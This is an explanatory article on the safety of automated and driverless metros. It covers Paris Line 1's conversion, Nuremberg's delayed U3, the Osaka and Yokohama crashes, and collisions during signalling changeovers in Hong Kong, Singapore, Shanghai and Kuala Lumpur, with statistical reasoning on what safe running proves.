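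| May 2010 | The new control centre opens |
| April 2011 | Bastille becomes the last station to receive doors |
| July 2011 | Empty automatic trains start running by day between driven trains |
| September 2011 | RATP receives the main safety approval |
| 3 November 2011 | The first eight unattended trains enter passenger service, after final approval |
| 16 February 2013 | The whole line is unattended |

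By November 2011, workers had carried out about 13,500 jobs along the line. RATP required the manufacturers to build test benches in their factories and used a test track at Valenciennes, so it needed fewer nights on Line 1 itself. It also fitted the new control equipment to one of the old trains and ran that train at night to show that the old and new systems could safely work together. Stations closed for a weekend while concrete dried, and parts of the line closed on some evenings and Sunday mornings for the final tests. About 0.7% of passengers had to change their journeys.

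RATP limited how much of the automation was new. It invited bids from five firms, all with a system already in use elsewhere, and chose Siemens. It based the specification on Line 14 and added two functions, one for slippery rails on the open-air section and one that let trains start or end their service anywhere on the line. Experience on Line 14 was therefore useful evidence for much of the new system, but it could not answer the questions raised by century-old platforms and a fleet that still included driven trains.

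### A hazard created by the doors

The platforms needed strengthening before they could carry doors. RATP chose half-height doors, which were easier to fit into the old stations. Those used in Japan were 1.1 to 1.2 metres high, so RATP tested taller, 1.5-metre doors on Line 13. The trial of several months showed that the doors were practical, but the engineers still had to change the design, which they adapted to each platform. ITS International's *Paris metro world first inaugurated today* puts the total at 954 doors.

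The platform doors reduced the risk of falling onto the track but created another danger at curved stations. The train could not sit close to the whole platform, so a passenger might be trapped between the closed train doors and the closed platform doors. On a conventional line, the driver would be expected to notice this and wait, but an unattended train needed another safeguard.

RATP fitted an emergency bar on the track side of the platform doors wherever the gap was too wide, so that a trapped passenger could unlock them. The gaps were widest at the ends of the Bastille platforms, where RATP added laser sensors to detect a person in them. It also put a step with flexible rubber teeth below the platform edge to stop people from falling through the gap. The authorities required a separate safety analysis for Bastille. This was reasonable because a good record at ordinary platforms would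 not have covered this hazard.

The old trains also had to work with the new doors until they left the line. RATP fitted them with antennas to operate the doors, but their semi-automatic system stopped less precisely than the new one. Engineers visited London's Jubilee line, where drivers stopped trains at platform doors by hand, and concluded that the doors could allow for some stopping error. Rail Engineer reports that RATP achieved an error rate of one in 10,000. Washington's automatic trains overran about three times in 10,000 stops during their first months, although the two railways may not have counted errors the same way.

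A SIL 3 safety system controls the platform doors independently of the automatic train system, according to ClearSy's *Opening and closing Screen Doors Line 1 Paris* (2020). This independence makes it less likely that a single fault will both stop a train in the wrong place and open the platform doors there.

### Driven and unattended trains together

From July 2011, empty trains tested the new system in real traffic without passengers. Certifer, a French railway certification agency, took part in the certification. The trial could expose problems with signals, doors and communications, but it was too short to reveal much about rare failures. Even if eight trains had run for 15 hours on each of the 118 days before the opening, they would have accumulated only about 14,000 train-hours. By the 3/n rule, having no dangerous failures in that time would show that such failures occurred less than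 about once in 4,700 train-hours. The approval had to depend mainly on the design and on experience with similar systems.

Passenger service exposed further faults, mostly in onboard equipment, and fixing them took about two weeks. RATP then added automatic trains as the factory delivered them. About 20 were running when Rail Engineer described the project in 2012.

RATP laid the new signalling over the old and ran both from one control centre. Automatic trains stopped at the same red signals as driven trains, even though their own equipment could have let them follow more closely. This kept the rules consistent during mixed running but reduced capacity. Trains ran 105 seconds apart with the mixed fleet, and RATP expected to cut this to 85 seconds once every train was automatic. RATP kept the old signals after the conversion so that staff could drive trains by hand if the automatic system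 failed.

Mixed running also endangered staff who walked on the track, mainly near the ends of the line. RATP reserved some of the secondary tracks for automatic trains and divided the area into green zones, where staff could walk, and red zones, where they could not. It revised the procedures as the number of driven trains fell.

About 250 drivers worked on Line 1, and RATP had to agree with their unions on what the drivers would do next. Some moved to other lines, some stayed until they retired, and others trained for jobs in stations or the control centre. In the short term, RATP placed teams every four or five stations to help passengers and recover stranded trains.

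Line 4 followed almost the same sequence a decade later. RATP's *La ligne 4 automatisée entre dans une nouvelle ère* (2024) says empty trains began running automatically in June 2022, outside busy periods and with a supervisor present. Four automatic trains began carrying passengers in September, and the whole line became automatic on 17 December 2023. RATP had fitted platform doors at all 29 stations and again avoided a long closure.

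Mixed running lasted about 15 months on each line. On Line 1, its length depended largely on how quickly new trains were delivered, because RATP needed enough of them to replace the old ones. It is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence RATP thought it needed before removing the last drivers.

### Why Nuremberg opened late

Nuremberg planned to introduce unattended trains on a new line, the U3, before converting the existing U2. The two lines share part of their route, so the first unattended trains would have to run among driven U2 trains. VAG, the city's transport operator, wanted the U3 to open in time for the football World Cup in June 2006. In March 2006, Siemens asked for another 12 to 15 months to develop and test the system.

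Metro Magazine's *Germany's automated metro project delayed* calls mixed running the most difficult challenge VAG faced. Mixed running probably explains much of the delay. On a line with only unattended trains, designers can assume every train obeys the same commands with the same precision. Nuremberg's system also had to handle trains whose drivers controlled the starting, stopping and doors. According to Railway Technology, the shared route could not reach its planned 100-second interval until both lines were automatic.

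The line also missed its revised opening date of autumn 2007. German metros need approval from a technical supervisory authority, appointed by the state government, before they carry passengers. Railway Gazette's *Driverless operations start in Nürnberg* reports that VAG received permission to carry passengers on 30 April 2008 and ran its first driverless trains in public service on 4 May, without publicity. In *U3 success helps automatisation for the second time around*, VAG's managing director, Müller (2009), gives 15 June as the start of passenger operations and says this was on schedule. That schedule was about two years later than the original one.

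VAG and Siemens started converting the U2 that summer, immediately after opening the U3. They could therefore test unattended trains on the shared track before removing drivers from the older line. Paris had used Line 14 in a similar way, but its first unattended trains did not share track with driven ones.

### Detecting a person on the track

According to Railway Technology, Nuremberg rejected platform doors because fitting them would have disrupted the stations and because drivers on the U2 could not reliably line up their trains with the openings. The city instead installed equipment that detects a person or object on the track beside a platform. A detection triggers an emergency stop through the train control system and alerts the control centre, where staff can look at the platform through cameras.

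Fraunhofer's *Driverless rail vehicles* describes cameras and radar at the platforms, and sensors that raise an alarm if someone enters a tunnel. The train doors also detect trapped people and objects. PB Consult's *Unattended Automated Metro Nuremberg* calls detecting people on the platform tracks a critical issue because there are no platform doors. PB Consult, an engineering consultancy, helped plan the detection system and supported its testing.

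Real falls are too rare to provide enough tests of such a system, so engineers have to use dummies and other objects in different positions and lighting conditions. By the 3/n rule, 300 detections without a miss would show only that the system misses fewer than about 1% of similar cases. The result might not apply to a small child, or to someone lying close to the platform wall, unless the tests included such cases.

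The equipment also has to ignore harmless objects, such as newspapers and birds. Suppose a line has 25 stations with two tracks each, and the equipment at each track gives one false alarm a month. Trains would stop needlessly about 50 times a month, or nearly twice a day. Sudden braking can injure standing passengers. Making the equipment less sensitive reduces false alarms but makes it more likely to miss a person. A good detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same sensitivity setting.

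### Doors and sensors compared

Platform doors are the stronger protection because they prevent most falls, whereas sensors can respond only after someone is on the track. A train entering a station at 50 kilometres per hour and braking at 1.2 metres per second squared needs about 80 metres to stop, plus another 14 metres for each second of delay before braking. The train would therefore hit someone who fell 60 metres ahead of it, however quickly the sensors responded. Sensors help most when the person falls well before the train arrives, and may then work better than a driver whose view is blocked by a curve.

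Doors can also prevent delays by keeping people and objects off the track. But they can fail too, as they did on the curved platforms of Line 1, and a determined person can climb over a door 1.5 metres high. Sensors avoid the danger of trapping someone between the platform doors and the train doors. They also let trains stop slightly out of position, which matters while drivers are still stopping them by hand.

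Paris's experience weakens Nuremberg's argument about aligning trains with platform doors, but does not refute it. Line 1's old trains already had semi-automatic driving, so a machine usually stopped them at the doors, whereas drivers stopped the trains on the U2. Drivers on London's Jubilee line had stopped accurately enough for platform doors, but VAG might have needed wider doors, more training or equipment to help its drivers.

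Once the U2 had also become driverless, alignment was no longer a good reason to avoid platform doors, but installing them would still be disruptive. On Paris's Line 1, installation had meant closing each station for about a weekend and doing most of the other work at night. According to Rail Engineer's figures, installing the doors cost about €50 million, out of €600 million for the whole conversion.

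## Osaka 1993 and Yokohama 2019: unattended trains crash and staff return

By 2019 seven Japanese operators ran driverless lines, mostly with small rubber-tyred trains on their own concrete tracks. Two of these lines have had serious accidents. In Osaka a train failed to stop at the end of the line, and in Yokohama a train set off in the wrong direction. Both operators put staff back on the trains and later returned to running them unattended.

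### Osaka: an overrun with no track left

Osaka's Nanko Port Town Line began running without staff in October 1991, according to *無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会（第４回）* (2021), a set of papers from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT). On 5 October 1993, an automatic train ran past its stopping point at the Suminoe-koen terminus and hit the buffer. MLIT's list of major railway accidents records 215 people injured.

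An overrun at a terminus can end in a collision, while elsewhere on a line it usually causes only a delay. Automatic driving that is reliable enough for every other station can therefore be too unreliable for the last one, unless train protection also forces the train to slow down as it approaches the buffer.

Two years of unattended running without an accident had shown very little about this risk. By the 3/n rule, they showed only that accidents happen less often than about once every eight months. Staff rode the trains again after the crash, but by 2019 the line was back to running without them.

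### Yokohama: a train leaves in the wrong direction

The Kanazawa Seaside Line runs for 10.8 kilometres between Shin-Sugita and Kanazawa-Hakkei. It opened in 1989 with drivers, switched to automatic driving with crew aboard in 1992, and began running without crew in 1994.

At 8.15 p.m. on 1 June 2019, a five-car train with 25 passengers left Shin-Sugita on time but in the wrong direction. It ran about 24.5 metres and hit the buffer at 25 kilometres per hour, still under power. The buffer was designed for a braking train travelling at no more than 10 kilometres per hour. The crash injured 17 passengers, 12 of them seriously. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) traced the accident to a single broken wire.

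Two wires running the length of the train controlled which way the motors turned. A voltage on the F wire set the motors for outbound travel, away from Shin-Sugita, and a voltage on the R wire set them for inbound travel. In the first car, the bundle containing the F wire rested on the sharp edge of a steel plate. The manufacturer had used light wire with only 0.4 millimetres of insulation, because rubber-tyred trains have to be light. Six years of vibration wore through the insulation, and the wire short-circuited against the steel and melted.

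This fault should have tripped a circuit breaker, but the breaker also supplied the motor controllers and was rated at 15 amps. When investigators recreated the fault, the current stopped after about a quarter of a second, too soon to trip it. The board thought that a 5-amp breaker for the direction wires alone would very probably have tripped, and the emergency brake would then have kept the train from moving.

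The F wire broke two trips before the accident, while the train was travelling outbound. The motor controllers were built to keep the last direction if both wires went dead, so the train carried on to Kanazawa-Hakkei. It came back normally on the R wire, which was intact. At Shin-Sugita the train switched from the R wire to the broken F wire. With both wires dead, the controllers again kept the last direction, which was now inbound, towards the buffer.

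The train had carried passengers for at least half an hour with a broken direction wire. Its recorder logged the loss of voltage, but nothing alerted the control centre.

### Why nothing stopped it

Before the train left, the station equipment sent it a command to go outbound, and the train sent back a signal indicating that it was set for outbound. This signal came from a different wire, which selects the leading car.

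| Equipment | Signal it received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Station equipment | "Outbound", from the wire that selects the leading car | The reply matched the order, so it released the train |
| Motor controllers | An order to accelerate, but no voltage on either direction wire | They drove the train inbound |
| Backward-movement detector | No voltage on either direction wire | It did not operate |
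| Speed protection | A limit of 40 km/h, picked up by an antenna in the first car | It allowed the train to accelerate |

The designers had intended to take the reply from the direction wires, which would have exposed the fault. But when a train stopped slightly too far along a platform, the system could reverse the motors to move it back, a routine manoeuvre. The signal on the direction wires would then differ from the station's order and cause a false error. The designers avoided these errors by taking the reply from another wire, but this meant the station no longer checked the direction signal sent to the motors.

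The backward-movement detector failed for a related reason. Its maker had designed it for trains that roll back when starting on a hill. It compared how the wheels were turning with the signal on the direction wires, so it needed one of those wires to be live. The break that sent the train backwards therefore also disabled the detector.

Shin-Sugita did have protection against an arriving train failing to stop and hitting the buffer, as happened in Osaka. In the last section of track, a signal triggers the emergency brake if a train goes faster than 7.5 kilometres per hour. An arriving train picks up the signal through an antenna in its leading car, which is already in the section when the train stops at the platform. But this train was now set to leave outbound, so it was using the antenna at its other end, 24.586 metres short of the section. When the back of the train hit the buffer, that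 antenna was still 86 millimetres short of the section.

A slightly longer track would not have helped much. The equipment took half a second to recognise a new signal, and at 25 kilometres per hour a train travels about 3.5 metres in that time.

### The assumption that failed

The train belonged to the 2000 series, which entered service in February 2011. Its designers combined a direction circuit based on the line's older 1000 series with a motor controller used on ordinary railways. Both had worked well before and were safe in their original settings.

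| Train | How the motors received their orders | Effect of a broken direction wire |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trains | The order to accelerate normally got through only if a direction was set | The train did not move |
| 1000 series | Direction and acceleration used separate wires, and the controller had no memory | The train did not move |
| 2000 series | Direction and acceleration used separate wires, and the controller kept the last direction | The train moved in the last direction |

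The controller's maker had assumed the rest of the train would confirm the direction before sending an order to accelerate. The train manufacturer thought the controller used its stored direction only for braking. The two companies also disagreed about the backward-movement detector. The train manufacturer considered it an important protection that would stop any unintended reversal, but the detector's maker considered it an auxiliary function and not part of train protection.

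Between December 2008 and July 2010, the operator, the manufacturer and the suppliers met 63 times to discuss the design. They considered broken wires in part of the control circuit, but not in the direction circuit, and did not examine the effect of the controller's memory. The specification stated that the controller would keep the last direction if both wires went dead, but not what would happen if an order to accelerate arrived in that condition.

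The operator believed the manufacturer was responsible for the design of the whole train, while the manufacturer believed each supplier was responsible for the safety of its own equipment. The trains were the operator's first new fleet and the manufacturer's first design of this type. The board concluded that nobody had clearly been in charge of making the parts work safely together.

The kind of safety case EN 50129 describes might have closed this gap. The controller's supplier would have had to state its assumption as a condition of use, and the train's designers would have had to show that their design met it.

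### What 25 years of safe running had shown

The operator said this was the line's first accident since it opened in 1989 (The Japan Times, 2019). The line had run unattended for 25 of those years. Even if nothing had changed in that time, we could conclude from the 3/n rule only that accidents happened less often than about once every eight years.

The 2000 series was not in service for the first 17 of those years. The older trains could not have had this accident, so their record was no evidence about it. The 2000 series had run for just over eight years, which shows only that accidents happened less often than about once every three years.

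Even this is too favourable, because the rule assumes that the risk stays constant. Here the risk was rising as the insulation wore thinner. The board had similar wire vibrated against a steel edge, and the insulation lost over 10% of its thickness in 14 days. The operator inspected the wiring on 21 May, 11 days before the crash, and recorded it as good, but inspectors could not easily see where the bundle touched the steel.

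The older trains' clean record had also hidden a weakness. According to MLIT, their backward-movement detection would have failed too if the direction wire broke. The weakness never mattered because their motors would not have started with the wire broken.

The investigators settled the question by cutting the F wire on another 2000-series train in the depot. They set the train to go outbound, but when they started it, it went inbound. The operator could have run the same test before the trains entered service, but only if someone had considered that the direction wire might break.

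### Drivers for the summer

Controllers stopped every train on the line after the crash, and buses replaced them. On the night of 3 June, the operator tested the trains with drivers while ministry officials watched. Service resumed on 4 June with drivers aboard. The operator ran about 60% of the usual number of trains, and they accelerated more gently from stations.

The operator said at the time that it had found no problem with its operating system, but it later had to change the system's circuits and software. Putting drivers aboard was a sensible precaution while the cause was uncertain, and a driver could also have responded to this particular fault. The train took about eight seconds to reach the buffer. If it accelerated steadily and could brake about as hard as it accelerated, a driver could have stopped it in time by braking within roughly the first five seconds. The driver would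 have been facing away from the buffer but would have felt the train move the wrong way.

The operator made four changes to the control system before returning to automatic running. They appear in MLIT's *「無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会」中間とりまとめ* (2019), the interim report of a study group the ministry set up after the accident.

| Before the accident | After the changes |
|---|---|
| The station checked the wire that selects the leading car | The station checks the direction wires, and the train cannot leave if both are dead |
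| The motors kept the last direction if both wires were dead | The motors run only if one of the wires is live |
| The backward-movement detector did not work if both wires were dead | The emergency brake applies if the train moves while both are dead |
| A relay could reverse the motors to correct an overrun | The operator removed the relay, and staff correct the position by hand |

The first three changes still depend on the same two wires, but the train now stops if both go dead. The fourth removes a relay that could cause the same accident in another way. In late June, the operator and a government laboratory reported that a fault in this relay could swap the signals on the two wires, leaving only the wrong one live. Removing the relay makes an overrun harder to deal with on a train with no staff aboard, but eliminates one cause of a dangerous reversal.

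The study group accepted the changes on 19 July because the Railway Technical Research Institute had assessed them as effective and other operators already used similar measures. It left the decision to restart to the operator, after further safety checks. The operator also inspected the wiring on every 2000-series train and added protection where cables ran close to metal. Its hazard analysis of the automatic system found no other safety problems.

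Ministry officials attended overnight tests on 23 and 30 August. The second ended on the morning of 31 August, 13 weeks after the crash. Washington, by contrast, kept its trains in manual mode for 15 years. The operator could move quickly because investigators had found the fault, reproduced it and identified changes that would prevent it. A longer period with drivers would have added little evidence, because the wires would almost certainly have stayed intact and the new safeguards would not have been triggered.

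### What the other operators had to show

On 2 June, the day after the accident, the ministry alerted every railway and tramway operator in Japan. The next day it told the six other operators of driverless lines to take particular care where trains reversed direction. The operators posted staff to watch the platforms where trains began their journeys, and their controllers monitored departures more closely.

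The ministry relaxed these precautions in two steps. On 14 June, the study group confirmed that a broken direction wire would prevent the other operators' trains from moving, so those operators could withdraw the staff from their platforms. Controllers continued the closer monitoring while the group considered other causes. On 19 July, the group confirmed that the other lines could either prevent a reversal or safely stop a train that reversed, so the extra monitoring could end.

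Before a train left, the other operators' systems all compared the direction ordered by the station, the direction set in the motor controller and the direction registered by train protection. If these disagreed, the train did not move. Yokohama's system did not compare the station's order with the order reaching the motors. Comparing the seven systems before 2019 could have exposed this difference, but the ministry compared them only after the accident.

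The study group also asked operators to analyse what would happen if a train's brakes failed to apply, using two methods. Fault tree analysis works back from an accident to its possible causes, as the NTSB had wanted after BART's accident at Fremont. Failure mode and effects analysis works forward from a faulty component to its consequences. Either method could have revealed the danger of a broken wire if applied to Yokohama's direction circuit. The Japan Transport Safety Board noted that Japanese manufacturers seldom carried out such analyses for domestic trains, although foreign customers sometimes required similar work.

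In February 2021, the board recommended that the ministry make companies agree on who is responsible for the whole system, identify its hazards before design begins and check the finished design against those hazards. It also asked the ministry to consider turning these steps into formal requirements. The ministry responded the following month that it planned to ask manufacturers how Yokohama's arrangements had differed from those elsewhere before deciding what future unattended lines would need.

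### An attendant at the front

The board's advice concerned trains with no driver and no staff member at the front who can make an emergency stop. This matters because Japan has an intermediate grade, GoA2.5, for lines not fully separated from their surroundings. At this grade the system drives the train and a trained attendant without a driver's licence sits at the front, whereas at GoA3 the attendant can be anywhere on the train.

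An attendant at the front can watch for people and vehicles on the track, so the railway does not have to prove that a machine can detect them. The attendant could also stop a train that set off the wrong way, as a driver could have done at Shin-Sugita. But a train at 80 kilometres per hour, braking at one metre per second squared, needs about 250 metres to stop, so neither an attendant nor a driver could stop it in time if a car drove onto a level crossing 100 metres ahead.

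To justify replacing the driver with an attendant, a railway needs evidence that the attendant will notice danger and react as reliably as a driver. An attendant has less to do than someone driving by hand, and the monotony could make them less reliable. The fallback is also weaker if the attendant is not qualified to drive, because a train whose automatic driving fails may have to wait on the line for a qualified driver.

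The Yokohama accident happened while the ministry was studying automation on ordinary railways. A separate study group met that September, and its agenda in MLIT's *「鉄道における自動運転技術検討会」第３回* (2019) began with the accident, then covered model cases for urban and rural lines. It also included a plan by JR Kyushu, the main railway company on Kyushu, to base automatic driving on ATS-DK, a protection system that keeps trains within a calculated braking curve.

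## Hong Kong, Singapore, Shanghai and Kuala Lumpur: collisions during changeover and manual fallback

After the crashes in Osaka and Yokohama, staff took over from the automatic system and the trains ran safely. But the takeover itself can cause an accident. Between 2011 and 2021, four Asian metros had collisions while using a backup or changing from one signalling system to another.

| | Hong Kong, 2019 | Singapore, 2017 | Shanghai, 2011 | Kuala Lumpur, 2021 |
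|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mode | Two matching computers keep trains apart | Old signalling on most of the line, CBTC on an extension | Electronic signalling | Automatic trains with no driver |
| What the railway lost | Both computers, in a drill | The protected zone around one train | Signalling, after a power failure | Both control computers on one train |
| What took over | A third computer | CBTC, where the two systems met | Staff with telephones | A driver and the control centre |
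| Missing check | Whether the third computer had all its data | Whether CBTC had the train's true length | Where the trains were | Which way the train was going |
| Main remedy | A plan to open without the third computer | Separation of the two systems | Discipline of 12 people | A second driver, a speed limit and more drills |

### Hong Kong's third computer

In 2015 MTR, which runs Hong Kong's metro, ordered CBTC for seven lines from a joint venture of the signalling companies Alstom and Thales. Such systems usually have two computers for each stretch of line. One controls the trains, while the other keeps an up-to-date copy of its data and can take over at once. MTR's contract added a third, at a different station and with its own power supply, to make the signalling more reliable and available, according to the Legislative Council's *Updated background brief on upgrading signalling system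 for railway lines* (2021). If both the others failed, the third would get trains moving again sooner.

If a corrupted data item stops one computer, it may also stop any other computer that receives a copy. The contract required the supplier to guard against this, so the supplier withheld some data from the third computer. The *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), by Hong Kong's rail safety regulator, the Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), lists six kinds of withheld data. They included the data on conflict zones, which are places such as crossovers where routes meet and only one train may be present. When the third computer took control, it should have rebuilt this data by combining its stored list of zones with current information from the track.

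In June 2017 the supplier discovered that its software was still copying everything, and it changed the program the following month. MTR's investigation panel found three errors in this change, according to its report in the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *2019年3月18日港鐵荃灣綫新信號系統測試事故* (2019). The supplier's documents did not say that the third computer would lack the conflict-zone data. Because of a programming mistake, the routine for rebuilding the data did not run. The software also allowed the third computer to take control without the data.

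On the night of 18 March 2019, MTR and the supplier held a drill with 34 trains and no passengers. At about 2.34 a.m. they switched off the first two computers. The third took over, cancelled every train's route and brought the trains to a stop, as its designers intended. Controllers then released the trains one by one. Ten minutes after the takeover, the computer set a route into Central station across the path of a departing train. The arriving train's driver pressed the emergency button but could not stop in time, and his train hit the departing one at 19 kilometres per hour while the other was moving at 31. The collision damaged three of the departing train's cars, and one driver grazed a knee.

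The programming mistake would have been harmless if the software had blocked the third computer from taking control until it had the data. The trains had all stopped, and they would have stayed where they were.

### Why two years of testing missed the fault

The supplier had been testing on the line since late 2016, and its tests since October 2018 had shown that the third computer could take over and keep running trains. But neither the factory tests nor the track tests fully covered conflicting routes after a takeover. All three computers ran the same software, so the supplier did not repeat its earlier simulations of that software on the third. But the routine that failed mattered only on the third computer. The design documents listed other data that this computer would not receive but left out the conflict zones, so testers had no reason to check them.

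Further checks between October 2018 and February 2019 also missed the mistake. An independent software audit due that February was late, though EMSD's consultants thought it might not have found the mistake either. Simulators in Hong Kong and Toronto later reproduced the collision with the same software. Engineers could therefore have found the mistake without moving a train if they had thought to try that combination of events.

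MTR's independent safety assessor had given MTR a more general warning in February 2019, and again less than two weeks before the collision. It was not convinced that the system fully met international standards, and it considered the likelihood of an unsafe incident unacceptably high. MTR postponed the opening by six months but continued the drills. Nobody had asked the assessor to judge whether the system was ready for drills, only whether it was ready for passengers.

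MTR's panel concluded that there had been no clear reason to stop the drills. The supplier's safety documents placed no limit on the number of trains, and the assessor confirmed to the panel that it had not identified any specific situation that required the drills to end. TPD System Asia, one of EMSD's consultants, was more critical, finding that schedule and commercial pressure had driven the testing and that people had mistaken a PowerPoint presentation for permission to hold the drills.

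The panel, chaired by two senior MTR managers, was right that nobody knew of this fault. But the assessor doubted the supplier's process for finding and removing faults, which is mainly a reason to worry about faults nobody has found. MTR could have responded by using fewer trains in the drill, for which it had originally planned only four. The panel pointed out that two trains would have been enough for a collision, but the fault was more likely to appear with 34.

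The supplier replaced the team that had made the change and hired an outside software assessor. MTR extended its own assessor's work to cover test running and committed to upgrading its training simulator in Hong Kong to test more situations locally. The government decided to open the line with two computers while MTR reconsidered the third. The supplier's revised plan used a standardised design with a long record of use elsewhere, according to RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system may come in 2025* (2022).

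The line changed over on 15 March 2026, nearly eight years after the original target date. By then every train had run at least 200 kilometres under the new system, according to The Standard's *MTR Tsuen Wan Line new signaling system starts March 15*. On the first day some trains missed their stopping points and drivers had to correct them by hand, according to RTHK's *Minor issues, but new signalling system runs well* (2026).

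### Singapore: a wrong train length carried into service

In 2017 Singapore's East-West Line used two signalling systems. CBTC controlled trains on a new western extension, while the rest of the line still used fixed blocks and ran CBTC only in monitor mode. Trains changed from one system to the other at Pioneer station.

CBTC surrounds each train with a zone that other trains may not enter, which Singapore's officials called a protective bubble. On the morning of 15 November, one train lost this bubble as it left the depot because of a fault in its CBTC equipment. The system then applied a second bubble, which should also have limited the train to 18 kilometres per hour. But near Clementi station the train passed a track circuit that engineers had not yet modified for CBTC, which removed the second bubble too. Torque (2017) reported this sequence from the findings of the Land Transport Authority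 (LTA), Singapore's transport regulator.

*Joo Koon Train Collision*, a page on the enthusiasts' website Land Transport Guru, gives more detail from the official press conferences. CBTC now recorded the six-car train as three cars long. This made no difference under the old signalling, and the driver could not see the CBTC display on that part of the line, so the train carried passengers normally to the eastern end of the line and back. When it reached Pioneer and came under CBTC's control, the driver noticed and reported a problem, and staff decided to empty the train at Joo Koon, the next station.

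At Joo Koon, opening the platform doors by hand made the system treat the whole platform as occupied, which stopped the following train 36 metres away. When the driver of the faulty train closed the doors a minute later, this protection ended. CBTC still had no record of the rear half of the faulty train, so the following train started automatically and hit it at about 16 kilometres per hour. The collision injured 37 people (Khaw, 2018, *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*).

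Monitor mode is a low-risk way to gather evidence because the new system's mistakes don't affect the trains. At Pioneer they did, because CBTC took control with an error that had built up while it was only monitoring. Thales had connected the monitoring part of CBTC to the part that controlled trains just two days earlier, which may explain why nobody had seen the problem before. Checking each train's length and protection at the changeover would have caught the error.

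The opposition politician Gerald Giam asked how often trains had lost their protection without anyone noticing, and pointed out that the CBTC logs should contain the answer (Giam, *LTA's explanation raises more questions than answers*). The transport minister told parliament that the failures had to occur in a specific order and that the case had no precedent, even for Thales (Khaw (2018), *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*). A search of the logs would be better evidence than the absence of earlier collisions. At Rosslyn in Washington, a track circuit failed to detect trains for 17 years before the two near misses.

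Thales corrected the software and modified the track circuit. LTA also stopped running trains between Joo Koon and the next station on the extension, and passengers took a bus instead. Through service did not fully return until May 2018, when the whole line began using CBTC. The closure was inconvenient, but it removed the hazard even if the new software was faulty. Thales also set up a simulator in Singapore so that engineers could test the system under local conditions before using it in service.

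### Shanghai: separating trains by telephone

On 27 September 2011, a power failure disabled signalling on Shanghai's Line 10, which had opened the year before. Staff began directing trains by telephone, and the trains ran more slowly, according to Associated Press (2011). About 40 minutes after the failure, one train ran into the back of a stopped train. The collision injured more than 290 people, according to investigators (Xinhua's *Human error blamed for Shanghai subway train crash* (2011)).

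When telephone calls replace signals, the dispatcher has to establish that the track ahead is empty, and the station has to confirm this before it lets a train go. China Daily's *Negligence cited in subway accident* (2011) reports that the dispatcher gave orders without knowing exactly where the trains were, and that station staff accepted an order the rules required them to reject. If the staff assumed that the dispatcher knew the trains' positions, the railway had only one check instead of the two its rules required.

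BART's two-station rule also relied on people, but it left enough space that one mistake would not necessarily put two trains close together. BART's supervisors applied the rule every day, whereas Shanghai's staff had to start manual working partway through an afternoon's service, without the equipment that normally showed them where the trains were.

The authorities disciplined 12 people and dismissed the line's chief dispatcher. Punishment does not give dispatchers a better way to locate trains when the signalling fails, though it may make staff follow the rules more carefully.

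### Kuala Lumpur: driving the wrong way

Trains on Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya line normally run without drivers. Each has two onboard computers that communicate with the control centre, and either can run the train. At 6.26 p.m. on 24 May 2021, one of the computers on Train 40 failed. Staff took the passengers off and sent the train towards the depot, still in automatic mode. At 8.13 p.m. the second computer failed too, and the train stopped in a tunnel between KLCC and Kampung Baru stations.

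The control centre sent a driver to take Train 40 manually to Dang Wangi, where it could return to automatic mode. Controllers reserved the track for it and held Train 81, with 213 passengers, at KLCC. But the driver went the wrong way, towards KLCC. After about ten minutes, controllers released Train 81 without confirming that Train 40 was back in automatic mode (Malay Mail (2021)). The two trains collided head-on at 8.33 p.m. The crash sent 64 passengers to hospital, six of them to intensive care, according to *Communication breakdown led to LRT crash, probe concludes* (Mohsen (2021)). Bernama, the national news agency, gives 47 serious injuries and 166 others, a total equal to the number of passengers.

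The driver should have reported each track section number as he passed it, which would have shown controllers where the train was and which way it was heading. He did not report the numbers, and the controllers did not ask for them. The transport minister, Wee Ka Siong, said conditions in the tunnel could have made the numbers hard to identify. Free Malaysia Today's *Poor signal, delays pushed LRT driver to ignore SOPs* (2021) reports that poor communications and delays had also put the driver under pressure.

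The double computer failure was a coincidence for one train, as Wee said, but a railway should expect such coincidences across a fleet. Suppose each computer fails once in 1,000 hours. The 50-train metro imagined earlier, with two computers per train each running 6,000 hours a year, would have 600 failures a year. If each affected train then ran for another 107 minutes on its remaining computer, as Train 40 did, the second computer would also fail about once a year somewhere in the fleet. With computers ten times as reliable, this would happen about once a century. The control centre needs at least a clear plan even if a double failure is that rare, and a well-rehearsed one if it is likely every year.

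In response, the operator required two drivers on any manually driven train in the main tunnels, with one responsible for checking safety (The Star's *Dr Wee* (2021)). Drivers and controllers had to confirm which way the train was facing before it moved, and manual trains could go no faster than 20 kilometres per hour. At that speed, a train can stop in about 15 metres once its brakes are on. The limit does not slow an automatic train coming the other way, so the operator also changed the protection system to make other trains stop further from one that had lost contact.

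### Does more backup make a railway safer?

All four railways could have kept the trains where they were. Their backups were there to get trains moving again, which improved service availability but could improve safety only indirectly, by sparing passengers a long wait in a tunnel. The Hong Kong consultants found that nobody had made a clear case that the third computer was needed or would help. The third computer also weakened the case for the supplier's established two-computer system, because it required new software in the part that prevented collisions.

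Hong Kong's designers had good reason to make the third computer different, since another identical copy would have been vulnerable to the same corrupted data. But making it different meant writing new code, which could contain new errors. EMSD also reports the view of Felix Schmid, a signalling specialist at the University of Birmingham, that those involved had not realised how critical it was that they were making two major changes at once, introducing CBTC on a working railway and adding a new kind of standby computer.

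A railway that rarely uses a backup also gathers little evidence about it. Ten takeovers by the third computer without a dangerous failure would show, at 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 26% of takeovers are dangerous. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean takeovers. No metro will have that many in service, but a simulator can run them in a few weeks. Roderick Smith, a railway safety expert at Imperial College who advised EMSD, pointed out that simulations are limited by the situations their designers imagine. Engineers can partly get around this by having the simulator combine takeovers, routes and faults at random, instead of writing each test by hand.

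For its 2026 changeover, MTR temporarily kept the line's old signalling, in use since 1996, as a backup. This avoids the third computer's problem, because the old system had a long record of running the service. Running some trains on each system could still create Singapore's problem, so it is safest to switch the whole line at once, with the trains at a standstill.

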